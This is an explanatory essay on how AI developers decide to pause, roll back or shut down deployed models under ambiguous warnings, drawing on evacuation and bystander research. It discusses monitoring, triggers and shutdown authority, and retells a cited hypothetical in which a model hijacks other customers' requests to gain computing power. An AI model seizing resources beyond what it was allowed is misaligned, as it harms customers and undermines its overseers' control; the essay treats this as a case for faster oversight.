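# Deciding when to halt an AI deployment under ambiguous warnings: lessons from research on delayed evacuation

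## What does halting an AI system involve, and where can the time go?

Halting an AI system means stopping or withdrawing it, or stopping an activity that involves it, such as training or testing. A halt can be a temporary pause, a rollback of a released model or update to an earlier version, or a decision to hold back a planned release. The company that runs the system usually decides whether to halt it, often based on inconclusive signs of trouble.

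Halting an AI system takes time because people have to notice the first warning sign, work out what it means, agree to act and then switch something off. The system may keep serving users in the meantime. People who hear a fire alarm or a flood warning also often wait a while before leaving, and evacuation research on this delay may help explain why an AI developer hesitates and what might shorten the hesitation.

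### What a developer can stop

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Next they refine the model with further examples and feedback, alternating between refinement and tests. They combine it with other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful text, to make a usable product. They deploy the product inside the company or to outside customers, then monitor and update it.

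Most customers use a commercial model without having a copy of it, by sending requests to computers that the developer or a partner controls. They do this through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send the requests. Some developers also release a model to progressively larger groups, to find faults before everyone depends on it. A halt can therefore apply to the website, the API or the next stage of a release.

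| Point in the process | What the developer can halt | Who feels it most |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The run, which can later resume from a saved copy | The developer's own staff |
| Testing | The test itself, or the release that depends on its result | Staff and outside testers |
| Use inside the company | Staff access, or particular tasks | The developer's own staff |
| Staged release | The next group's access, or everyone's | Early customers |
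| General release | A feature, some users' access or the whole service | All customers, and products built on the model |
| Updates | The new version, by rollback | Customers who rely on the change |

Early halts disturb fewer people outside the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists elements that recur in companies' safety policies. One is a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has suitable protections in place. Another is a timetable for testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. Tests after deployment matter because some faults appear only when customers connect a model to other software or use it in ways that nobody tried beforehand.

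### From restricting one user to full shutdown

A developer whose model is already in use has many options short of switching it off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts them into five kinds. The paper is for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and draws on how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins.

- Restrictions on users: the developer blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list.
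- Limits on frequency: it caps the number of requests per hour, or the number of users or applications.
- Restrictions on capabilities or features: it filters outputs, shortens the stretch of text that the model can take into account, or stops customers from training the model further.
- Restrictions on use: it forbids high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing.
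- Shutdown: it removes the model from the market, cuts power to the computers that run it, or destroys the model and its associated data. It can also bar the model's return until independent reviewers approve.

O'Brien and colleagues use invented incidents to show how developers can combine these measures. In one, a developer raises the limit on hourly requests, and users then use its model for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. In another, attackers extract dangerous biological information faster than the developer can repair its filters. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected, but removes all access because it concludes that the attackers could hijack those accounts.

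The graded list exists because a full shutdown has harmful side effects. It can break products that other firms have built on the model, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. Customers may also move to a competitor that takes fewer precautions. O'Brien and colleagues expect these effects to grow as more products come to depend on each model; few outside products relied on Microsoft's chatbot Tay when the company withdrew it after 16 hours. They therefore advise developers to arrange substitutes in advance for critical customers, such as an earlier version of the model, ordinary software or human staff.

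Press coverage of AI failures shows a similar spread of responses. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses in 6,893 incident reports. They separated restrictions on a system or its features from limits on where, or for what purposes, people may use it. OpenAI imposed a regional limit in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the national data protection authority. The classification covers responses that the press reported, whether or not anyone carried them out, and cannot show how quickly companies acted.

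### Why nobody can recall published weights

All five kinds of response depend on control over access. When a developer hosts a model, each request passes through computers where the developer or a contracted partner can refuse it. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A person with a copy can run the model on other machines, and the requests never reach the developer.

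Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them or post them elsewhere, and the developer cannot make those people install a corrected version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers that the developer gives up over each downloaded copy: monitoring use, limiting requests, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. Trouble also becomes harder to detect because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes, developers can no longer watch for patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. A developer's last chance to halt every copy of an open-weight model therefore comes before publication. Theft of the weights has much the same effect as publication.

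### Ambiguous warnings

An ambiguous warning is a signal that either real danger or a harmless cause could produce. *Facing ambiguous threats* (Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2006) examines how organisations respond to such warnings, mainly through the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Foam had damaged the shuttle's wing, and the people responsible for the flight had to judge what the damage meant before they knew the outcome.

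AI developers receive several kinds of ambiguous warning. Complaints about an assistant may double because an update made its answers worse, or because a sale doubled the number of customers. Experienced testers may feel uneasy about a new model that has passed every formal test, either because they have sensed a fault the tests do not measure or because they are not used to a change of style. A monitoring system may flag an account for sending hundreds of requests that resemble an attack, when the account belongs to a security firm the developer has hired to attempt such attacks.

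Security teams call the hired attacker's alert a benign positive, because the monitor correctly detected activity that somebody had approved. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish it from a false positive, in which the monitor was wrong, and from a true positive, which is a real incident. The staff who receive the alert cannot tell at first which of the three they have. From here on, "false alarm" means any warning or halt that turns out to have had no real danger behind it, including a benign positive.

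More evidence would usually settle whether to halt the system, but any harm continues while the developer gathers it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which risk ineffective or harmful measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for certainty. A developer with a doubtful alert has the same problem over hours or days.

### The four stages of halt delay

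Halt delay is the time from the first available warning to a completed halt. A warning is available once it exists somewhere, even in an unread message. The delay has four stages. The first, noticing, lasts until somebody who could respond becomes aware of the warning. In the second, interpreting, people work out what the warning means and how serious it is. The third, deciding, ends when a person with authority orders a halt. The fourth, carrying out the halt, ends when the system, or the affected part of it, has stopped.

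Engineers who repair cloud services use a related division. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tracks incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024 through detection, triage (finding the right team), diagnosis and mitigation. Triage and diagnosis are both part of interpreting. There is no separate stage for deciding, probably because everyone agrees that a service that has stopped working should be repaired. But when a product still works for most customers, arguing over whether to stop it can take longer than stopping it.

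Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions, and the assistant's developer releases an update at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The new version begins to tell some customers that they can return sale goods for a full refund, which the shop does not allow. Something similar happened at Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot made up a refund policy. Popchanovska and colleagues include that incident in their data.

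| Stage | Clock time | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Monday 10:00 to 14:00 | The first complaint waits in a queue until a supervisor at the developer sees that refund complaints have doubled | 4 |
| Interpreting | Monday 14:00 to Tuesday 16:00 | A weekend sale could explain the rise. The supervisor asks the shop whether its rules have changed, waits for a reply and reads old conversations | 26 |
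| Deciding | Tuesday 16:00 to Wednesday 11:00 | A rollback would also remove an improvement that other customers wanted, so the product manager leaves the question for the next morning's meeting | 19 |
| Carrying out | Wednesday 11:00 to 12:00 | Engineers restore the earlier version and check it | 1 |

The halt delay is 4 + 26 + 19 + 1 = 50 hours. A perfect detector that reported the fault to the supervisor at the first complaint would remove the four hours of noticing and leave 46. Halving the 45 hours of interpreting and deciding would save 22.5 hours. If the assistant gives 30 wrong refund answers an hour, it gives 1,500 during the original delay, 1,380 with the perfect detector, and 825 with the faster interpreting and deciding.

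A smaller halt does better than either. If the supervisor had permission to switch off only the refund answers and pass those customers to human staff, and this took half an hour, the wrong answers would stop at 14:30 on Monday, after about 135 of them. The investigation could then take as long as necessary. Faster detection can save at most the time it takes to notice the problem. The proportions here are invented, and if the complaints had gone unread for a month, the detector would have been the better choice.

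The Microsoft incidents both support and complicate this arithmetic. People reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, against 13.7% in other cloud services, so there was plenty of room to improve noticing. Engineers also resolved incidents faster when automatic monitors, rather than people, reported them. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the alerts, which often named the failing service and linked to a troubleshooting guide. Such information shortens interpreting. Greater sensitivity alone does not, and it can even lengthen that stage, since engineers must investigate every false alarm, and 11.0% of the monitors' generative-AI alerts were false. Most of the serious incidents were slow services or failed deployments, and only 14.5% were invalid output, so the figures are a loose guide to warnings about dangerous behaviour.

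Carrying out a halt is often the shortest stage for a hosted model. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented ways to slow access, suspend a customer, retire a version or close a whole platform, and found that four vendors already offer some of these procedures. Halting is harder when other systems depend on the faulty one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore makes it a safety requirement that no such dependency may block a rollback or an emergency shutdown. It also requires detection and intervention together to be faster than the AI system's own safety-relevant actions, which is hard if a committee has to meet before anyone can intervene.

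Another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented incidents shows how preparation can help in the middle stages. Shortly after 1 a.m., a model starts to hijack other customers' requests to gain computing power, and about 15% of requests receive irrelevant answers. The share rises to 30% over the next hour. Only a tenth of these answers reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory, and an automatic rule cuts off most customers once 3% of all responses are marked this way. If customers marked every irrelevant answer they saw and nothing else, the rule would apply only when the share reached 30%, at around 3 a.m. The security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m. The chief executive is asleep, but the team leader has written authority to shut the model down completely, and does so.

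Between receiving a warning and acting on it, people talk, watch others and seek more information. Evacuation researchers call this milling. One part of it is confirmation seeking, in which people look for a second source before they believe or act on the warning. A supervisor who writes to the shop and waits for a reply before halting an AI system seems to be doing something very similar.

The automatic rule and the team leader's written authority are both triggers, which are rules fixed in advance that specify which signal leads to which action, by whom and how soon. Companies do not always supply these details. One company's policy provides for pausing development and, as a last resort, removing a model from the market, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that it did not specify precisely what would lead to either step. *AI Security Priorities* (2026)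 calls for standard instructions on when to suspend further training, revoke access or roll back a model, and for exercises to test them before companies adopt them widely. A trigger that applies at the slightest sign would nearly eliminate the interpreting and deciding stages, but it would repeatedly stop useful systems for no good reason. The practical question is which trigger designs shorten those two stages without causing too many needless halts.

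## Why do people delay leaving after a warning?

People rarely leave as soon as they are warned. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research since the 1970s, attributes the delay to three activities. People mill, trying to work out whether they are in danger. They wait until the family is together, which can mean fetching children from school or arranging to take the pets. They also prepare, for instance by packing, filling the car with fuel or securing the house. Milling happens whatever the hazard and however the warning arrives. Of the three activities, it most resembles a supervisor's wait for a reply from the shop, and researchers explain it in three main ways.

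### Deciding together what is going on

The sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian developed emergent norm theory, which assumed that people in a crowd are reasoning about a situation for which they have no rule. EBSCO's overview of the field presents their work as a response to two earlier theories that treated crowd behaviour as a kind of illness. In contagion theory, emotion spreads from person to person until nobody thinks clearly. In early versions of convergence theory, people gather because they already share the same violent impulses.

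The process begins with an event that ordinary habits do not cover, such as a loud bang in an office. The bang could mean several things, so people look at each other and talk. Somebody suggests an explanation, and others add what they have seen or heard. The group gradually accepts one explanation, and with it a rule about what people there should do, such as wait for instructions or leave by the stairs. Nobody planned this rule, which is the emergent norm, and most of the group then follows it.

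*Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a man high in the south tower of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. He heard a sound from the north tower, which the first aircraft had just hit. He left his office for a spot where he could see his colleagues, to share what he had noticed, discuss what to do and hear what the consensus would be.

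According to PreventionWeb, Turner and Killian saw milling as rather disorganised but still guided by the group's emerging norms, and the sociologist Dennis Mileti later applied the idea to warnings.

Vigo, Aguirre and Wenger (1998) tested the theory with a survey of 415 people who worked at the World Trade Center when a bomb exploded there in February 1993. The size of a person's group and the existing relationships within it both helped to predict when the person left, as the theory implies. The two factors also interacted in ways the researchers had not expected. *Collective Behavior In the September 11, 2001 Evacuation* identifies three influences on people's decision to leave in 2001: their social location, the role of leaders and how much threat they perceived.

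These results support the idea that people decide together. They are weaker evidence of how long a group will take to decide or what it will choose. A group can agree within seconds to run, or it can agree to sit still, as groups did in a well-known experiment where smoke seeped into a waiting room. To explain delay, the theory must also explain what people are trying to settle.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

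*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a report for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, reviews more than 200 studies of warning systems and public response and arranges the findings as a sequence.

- **Hearing.** A listener may be out of range, or so used to the radio as background noise that the words do not register.
- **Understanding.** The listener gives the warning a meaning, and people differ. One pictures a wall of water and another pictures a stream around the ankles. Some people take a 50% chance as near certainty, while others take it as unlikely.
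- **Believing.** The listener judges whether the warning is genuine and accurate.
- **Personalising.** A listener may believe that the river will flood and still think that the water will reach only other people's houses.
- **Deciding and responding.** The listener chooses what to do and tries to do it. A family may decide to leave and then lose time because the dog is missing.
- **Confirming.** The listener rings a neighbour, tries another station or looks out of the window.

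Confirming the warning comes last in the list but affects every other stage. A telephone call can clarify what a warning means, make it more believable, or reveal that the neighbors are already packing. Mileti and Sorensen consider such calls the main reason telephone lines become busy after a public warning. They found that people who have just received a warning have too little information and want more, and are rarely overwhelmed by it.

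*The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) describes a later version of this sequence, which people repeat each time they receive new information. Three messages over an afternoon may therefore lead to three rounds of interpretation, particularly if the messages disagree.

Mileti and Sorensen accept that people can go through the stages in a different order or skip some. The sequence is therefore a good checklist of places where a response can stall, but a poor way to predict how long someone will take to respond. The evidence behind it is also uneven. For example, the findings on who hears a warning come largely from simple statistics in single case studies. Mileti and Sorensen reviewed only warnings that affect whole communities and left out building fires, which already had their own literature.

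### The choice between leaving and carrying on

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on much of the same research but gives more attention to the choice people face. The model begins with three kinds of input: physical signs such as smoke, other people's behaviour, and warning messages. A person has to be exposed to this information, pay attention to it and understand it before it shapes their views of the threat, the possible responses, and the authorities and others involved. The person reaches the five decisions below only after forming these views. The hurricane examples are invented.

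| Decision stage | What the person needs to know | A household on the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | Is the hurricane really coming here? |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Will the water reach our street? |
| Search for actions | What could I do? | Drive inland, go to a shelter, or stay upstairs |
| Assessment of actions | Which of these is best? | Drive to a cousin's house |
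| Implementation | Do I have to do it now? | Leave tonight, or after work tomorrow? |

A person who gets a clear answer moves on to the next row. If the answer is unclear, they look for more information, which means working out what they need to know, who could tell them, and whether they need to know it immediately. Lindell and Perry warn that an ambiguous message can keep people searching until it is too late to act. But if the source is highly credible, some people will leave without asking why.

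The last row of the table accounts for a kind of delay that the earlier theories tend to miss. People can accept that the danger is real, know what to do, and still delay, because leaving takes time and money they would rather spend on something else. They look for more information and protect their property when they believe they have more time than they need to get away.

That belief can be badly wrong. Suppose a household expects a hurricane in 12 hours and a three-hour drive to safety. It thinks it has nine hours to spare, so it spends six checking forecasts and boarding up windows. If storm traffic makes the drive take eight hours, the household had only four hours to spare, and it will still be on the road two hours after the hurricane arrives. Lindell and Perry describe this mistake in hurricane evacuations, where many people wait until the last minute and fail to allow for bad weather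 and heavy traffic.

As with Mileti and Sorensen's sequence, few people follow every step of the model in order. Lindell and Perry also concede that its three sets of perceptions may not explain enough of why some people act and others do not. A model with so many optional steps is hard to refute, but its most useful claim is fairly specific: uncertainty at any stage leads people to search for information, which takes time.

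### What people did in the World Trade Center

The World Trade Center evacuation gave researchers an unusual chance to measure the delay. The first aircraft hit the north tower at 8:46, and a second hit the south tower at 9:02. Averill and colleagues studied the evacuation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They telephoned 803 survivors chosen at random from lists of people with building passes, 440 from the north tower and 363 from the south. They also held 225 longer interviews face to face. The telephone percentages for each tower have a margin of error of about five points.

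Delay here is the time from when a person first realised something was wrong until they left the floor. The table shows how many minutes it took for a quarter, half and three-quarters of survivors to leave.

| Tower and floors | A quarter | Half | Three-quarters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, basement to 42 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5.7 |
| North, 43 to 76 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.8 |
| North, 77 to 91 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 7.4 |
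| South, basement to 42 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6.3 |
| South, 43 to 76 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 7.1 |

Most delays were short, but a few people stayed for more than half an hour, which raised the averages above the medians. Some of the longer delays near the impact had little to do with hesitation, since people there had to deal with blocked doors, smoke and injured colleagues.

Before leaving, survivors mostly talked to each other.

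| Activity before leaving | North tower (%) | South tower (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to others | 70 | 75 |
| Gathered personal items | 46 | 57 |
| Helped others | 30 | 34 |
| Searched for others | 23 | 32 |
| Talked on the telephone | 16 | 16 |
| Shut down computers | 6 | 7 |
| Continued working | 3 | 6 |

About 28% of survivors in the north tower and 18% in the south said they had actively looked for more information. About four in ten of them never found it. Others got confirmation at once. Two minutes after the first impact, a man on the 78th floor of the north tower called the Port Authority police, who were responsible for the site, and asked whether his office should evacuate. The officer told him to leave right away.

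Averill and colleagues built a statistical model to find out which factors predicted delay. It included what people saw, heard or smelled, which floor they were on, any information they received without asking, how much danger they felt, whether they sought information, and what they did before leaving. In the main path for the north tower, signs of damage and a high floor led people to look for information. Looking for information led them to take actions, such as telephoning or collecting belongings, that delayed their departure. The path in the south tower was the same, except that a sense of danger also encouraged people to seek information and get ready.

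The model accounted for 49% of the variation in delay in the north tower and 56% in the south, which is high for research of this kind. In both towers, feeling in danger affected delay only indirectly, through what it led people to do. Being on a higher floor prompted more searching and preparation, which increased delay, but after accounting for the other factors in the model, people on higher floors left sooner.

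Some of these findings are weaker than they look. The strongest predictor of delay was doing something before leaving, but as Averill and colleagues acknowledge, anything a person does before leaving takes time. The link between physical signs and delay is also uncertain. In this model, seeing smoke or damage makes people leave later. In the study's second model, of how long people spent on the stairs, leaving late makes people see more smoke and damage. Both may be true, but interviews after the event cannot easily separate the two effects. The study also isn't independent support for the warning sequence, because Mileti helped write both and the team chose its variables to fit existing evacuation theory.

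Delay mattered far more in the upper part of the south tower than in the north tower. The first impact destroyed every staircase at and above the 92nd floor of the north tower, so the 1,355 people who died there could not have escaped however quickly they reacted. Most people lower down had over an hour and a half to leave, so a few minutes of conversation seldom decided whether they lived. In the south tower, about three-quarters of the people above the 78th floor got below the impact zone before the second aircraft struck, and 619 of those still in or above it died.

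### Relying on survivors' memories

Those 619 people could not be interviewed, which distorts the figures. Survivors from the upper floors of the south tower reported an average delay of 4.2 minutes, against 7.1 minutes on the middle floors. Most of the people who took longest to leave the upper floors died, so the shorter average doesn't show that people there reacted faster.

Suppose the slowest quarter of a group dies and researchers interview the rest. The middle survivor was faster than half of the survivors and everyone who died, or 62.5% of the original group, so the reported "typical" delay is too short. Averill and colleagues did not estimate the size of this bias, and they left these floors out of their comparisons of delay.

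The survivors who answered were recalling individual minutes from more than two years earlier. When Averill and colleagues asked people in the south tower whether they had started to leave before the second impact, 91% said yes. The figure they calculated from the number of minutes people reported was 86%, a difference within the margin of error. In the north tower, 14% of telephone respondents said they had received information over the loudspeakers, although damage had probably silenced the system and nobody in the face-to-face interviews mentioned hearing it after the impact. NIST also analysed 745 published accounts by 435 survivors of the two towers. These accounts add detail, but they also depend on memory and on what the press chose to print.

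Wildfire researchers can now estimate when households left from anonymised mobile phone location records, as they have for the 2019 Kincade fire in California. These records do not depend on memory, and they can include people who would never answer a survey. But a phone that stays at home until 9 p.m. produces the same record whether its owner is asleep, arguing with a neighbour about the smoke or loading the car. Location data can therefore improve estimates of how long people delay, but researchers still need interviews to learn why and to tell milling from preparation.

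### Finishing what they were doing

People sometimes delay for reasons other than uncertainty. An office worker in the lower part of the north tower felt the building sway about seven times and saw debris falling into the street, but collected some belongings and switched off the computer before heading for the stairs. The worker already knew enough to leave, so more information would not have shortened the delay.

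This attachment to routine needs a different remedy from milling. Clearer warnings can shorten milling, but they do much less for somebody who accepts the warning and still wants to finish a task. The two can be hard to tell apart. Another person in the north tower went back to the fax machine to resend a fax that had failed. Habit may explain part of this, but the person also reported feeling safe because documentaries had given the impression that the building was secure. A colleague in the south tower packed for the gym, expecting to come back afterwards. Both carried on with their day because they thought the danger was small or somewhere else.

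Collecting belongings is harder to classify, because a bag may hold house keys, money or medicine, and fetching it can be sensible preparation. Averill and colleagues estimate that it usually took less than a minute, whereas finding coworkers and persuading them to leave could take much longer. About half of the survivors gathered their things, but this cannot explain most of a five-minute delay. The statistical model does not measure how much routine contributed overall, because it combines telephone calls, collecting belongings and every other activity in a single category.

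The 1979 fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, is a common example of how routine can delay escape. Accounts of the fire describe restaurant customers who stayed to finish their meals or to pay. They may have doubted that there was a fire, or they may have believed it but been unwilling to abandon their meals or leave without paying. Both would have looked the same to an observer, and the customers who could have explained why they stayed may have died in the fire.

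At King's Cross underground station in London in 1987, flames suddenly engulfed the ticket hall about a quarter of an hour after the first report of a fire on an escalator. Thirty-one people died. Many passengers had continued their usual journeys in the meantime, partly out of habit and partly because those in charge had not yet told them to do anything else. Trains were still stopping at the station, and police were sending passengers up another escalator towards the ticket hall.

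### What milling is good for

Warnings are sometimes false, and people who check them can find out. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state, announcing an incoming ballistic missile and telling people to take shelter. The agency posted on social media about 13 minutes later that there was no missile, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. People who looked for a second source could therefore have learned the truth about 25 minutes before those who waited for the next alert. They could also have taken shelter before checking, so they did not have to stay exposed while they searched.

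Checking also helps when the danger is real. Lindell and Perry conclude that confirming a warning can make people more likely to follow official advice, even though they start later. People who understand a hazard are also better able to choose the right protection. In the north tower, one survivor opened a stairwell door, saw smoke, shut the door and went to find another staircase. Running for the nearest exit would have been quicker but might have been more dangerous.

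Some people leave when they cannot get clear information. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to go. Mileti and Peek report that 83% of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Needless departures can put others at risk by filling the roads that people closer to the danger need.

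Seeking confirmation can delay people from leaving if the source is wrong. At 9:00 a.m. an announcement in the south tower told people that their building was secure and that they should return to their offices. A survivor from one of the 30s floors had already started down the stairs, but took a lift back up after hearing it. The survivor was on the telephone telling a spouse that everything was fine when the second aircraft hit at about 9:03. A second announcement at 9:02 had said people could leave if conditions on their floor warranted it, but far fewer survivors remembered hearing it. Others ignored the first announcement, including one who had been through the 1993 bombing and had learned not to trust what the Port Authority said.

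Milling works when a reliable source answers quickly and people can protect themselves while they wait. When nobody knows the answer, or the answer people get is wrong, milling uses up time and can send people back into danger. *Milling and public warnings* (2018) found that longer messages make people less inclined to search for more information, presumably because the messages answer more questions at the start.

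### Panic and "normalcy bias"

Popular accounts blame bad decisions in disasters either on panic, which makes people flee without thinking, or on a "normalcy bias," which makes them assume that everything is fine.

The evidence for panic is weak. Lindell and Perry state that it rarely occurs, and that poor responses more often result from poor information than from faulty thinking. Mileti and Sorensen list public panic among the myths that field research contradicts. In the World Trade Center, about a third of survivors helped somebody else before leaving. One group used an evacuation chair to carry a wheelchair user down from a floor in the 60s. People did scream, and some were terrified. Survivors may also prefer not to remember their worst moments. But fear is different from unreasoning flight, and frightened people commonly talked, helped each other and walked down the stairs.

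Normalcy bias is better supported. Lindell and Perry cite research in which people routinely try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they are not. The World Trade Center interviews partly fit this. Only 41% of survivors in the north tower felt at first that their lives were at risk, although an aircraft had just hit the building. The figure rose to 52% before they left.

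However, normalcy bias is often a circular explanation of delay. Somebody stays at a desk during an alarm, and an observer attributes this to normalcy bias when the only evidence for the bias is that the person stayed. To explain the delay, the bias would have to predict who will stay, and it would have to differ from a reasonable expectation based on experience.

That second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose an office has 20 false alarms and drills a year, and one real fire every ten years. Someone who expects each alarm to be harmless will be right 200 times out of 201 over a decade, and has made no error of reasoning. Leaving may still be wise, because walking downstairs takes little effort and staying could be fatal. But a person who stayed would then be making a mistake in weighing the consequences, not in judging what is normal. Researchers could show a real bias by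 finding that people give a warning less weight than their experience justifies, but the World Trade Center study did not test this.

The interviews suggest that people's particular beliefs explain delay better than a universal bias towards normality, which cannot account for why people with similar experience responded differently. Two survivors from the 70s floors of the north tower had been there during the 1993 bombing. One thought the response in 1993 had been too slow and resolved to get out as quickly as possible. The other had learned to expect instructions over the loudspeakers and stayed on the floor waiting for them.

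## Are groups slower to act than individuals?

In laboratory experiments, people usually take longer to act on a warning when they are with others than when they are alone. The group may still act quickly, because only one member needs to raise the alarm. The best-known evidence on both points comes from an experiment in which researchers let smoke into a waiting room.

### The smoke-filled room

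Latané and Darley (1968, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*) invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a small room, whitish smoke began to come through a wall vent and continued until the room was thick with it. The researchers watched from outside and timed how long it took for somebody to leave and report the smoke. If nobody did, they ended the session after six minutes.

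Some students waited alone. Others waited with two actors who had instructions to stay calm and keep writing. The rest waited in groups of three students who knew nothing about the smoke.

| Who was in the room | Sessions | Sessions in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two actors | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

A group of three was half as likely as a single student to report the smoke, although any of its three members could have done so. If each member independently had a 25% chance of ignoring the smoke, all three would ignore it only 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and somebody would report it in 98% of sessions. With only eight groups in the sample, the true reporting rate for groups could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. Even 76% is far below 98%, so the students must have influenced one another. The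 evidence that three people together are less likely to report smoke than one person alone is weaker, because single students also reported it about 76% of the time.

Groups were also slower. The lone students who reported the smoke did so within about four minutes. By then, only one of the 24 students in groups of three had reported it. Part of the difference arose before anyone had to interpret the smoke. A student alone typically noticed it in under five seconds, whereas the first person in a group took 20 seconds. Latané and Darley thought that people on their own look around freely, while people among strangers keep their eyes on their work to avoid staring.

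Students who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire. They suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or smog the researchers had added to imitate city air. Two students from different groups thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly, and neither seemed bothered. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. If that is typical, asking employees whether their colleagues' calm affected a decision will not reveal much.

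### How three worried people can reassure each other

Latané and Darley thought the students took one another's calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when the members of a group privately have doubts but each believes the others have none.

Suppose three engineers are reviewing an AI model before its release. Each starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a dangerous fault, and would ask for a pause if the chance reached 30%. Each has privately noticed a different oddity that is six times as likely to appear if the fault exists as if it does not, which raises their estimate to 40%. That is enough to speak up, but all three wait to see what the others think, so nobody says anything. Each assumes that a colleague would keep quiet half the time if there were a fault, and always if there were not. Seeing two colleagues keep quiet therefore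 divides each engineer's odds of a fault by four, which lowers their estimate to about 14%, below the level at which they would ask for a pause.

| What an engineer takes into account | Odds of a fault | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The starting estimate | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One private oddity | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| One private oddity and two quiet colleagues | 6 to 36 | 14% |
| All three oddities, if the engineers had shared them | 216 to 9 | 96% |

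All three engineers' estimates are now below 30%, and the release goes ahead. They were wrong to treat silence as informative, because everyone was quiet while waiting and would have been just as quiet if the fault were real. The 96% depends on the oddities being independent, so it would be too high if all three came from the same faulty test. But if the engineers had written down their estimates before the meeting, they would at least have seen that all three were 40%.

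Embarrassment can produce the same silence. An engineer may still believe there is a 40% chance of a fault but not want to be the person who stopped a release over nothing. The students' explanations suggest that they misjudged the smoke and were not hiding their fear, but they may have talked themselves into a convenient belief or been unwilling to admit embarrassment afterwards. The cause matters because sharing information corrects a misreading, whereas an embarrassed person needs to know that a false alarm will not damage their reputation.

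Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that people hesitate to leave mainly because they worry about seeming afraid. People find it just as hard to be first on a dance floor, to correct a professor's equation in front of a class or to wear a cape in public. Grace suggests that walking out of a room can look like an attempt to lead the others, which is humiliating if nobody follows. Announcing "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person" should make leaving easier if people worry about seeming to lead, but harder if they worry about seeming afraid. Grace expects it to make leaving easier, but bases this on introspection.

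Grace also questions whether the groups were wrong. The smoke was harmless, and people on their own may be too nervous. Someone sitting with two calm strangers has some reason to feel reassured, so the 10% figure is less alarming than it seems. The objection is weaker for the groups of three students, because none of them had evidence that the smoke was safe and each stayed calm partly because the others did.

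### Leaving it to somebody else

The same two psychologists tested another explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for helping when they know that others could help. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let students overhear what sounded like another student having an epileptic seizure. Some believed that they alone could hear it, and others believed that one or four more people were listening from elsewhere. Of those who thought they were alone, 85% reported the seizure, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. The listeners could not see one another, so calm faces could not have reassured them, and they had less reason to feel embarrassed.

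The person having the seizure may have been no worse off with five listeners than with one. If each of the five had an independent 31% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 84% (1 − 0.69⁵), almost the same as with a single listener. A 2008 reanalysis by the psychologist Daniel Stalder found that when bystanders were apart but knew about each other, larger groups were more likely to provide help. This suggests that a group does worst when its members can watch one another, as they could in the smoke experiment.

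Diffusion of responsibility alone can also harm a group if the helper has to give something up. The magazine The Psychologist describes an economic game in which each player imagines running a market stall that earns $1 a day. Sometimes the market manager needs one stallholder's help, and whoever helps loses half a day's earnings. If nobody helps, every stallholder pays a $1 fine.

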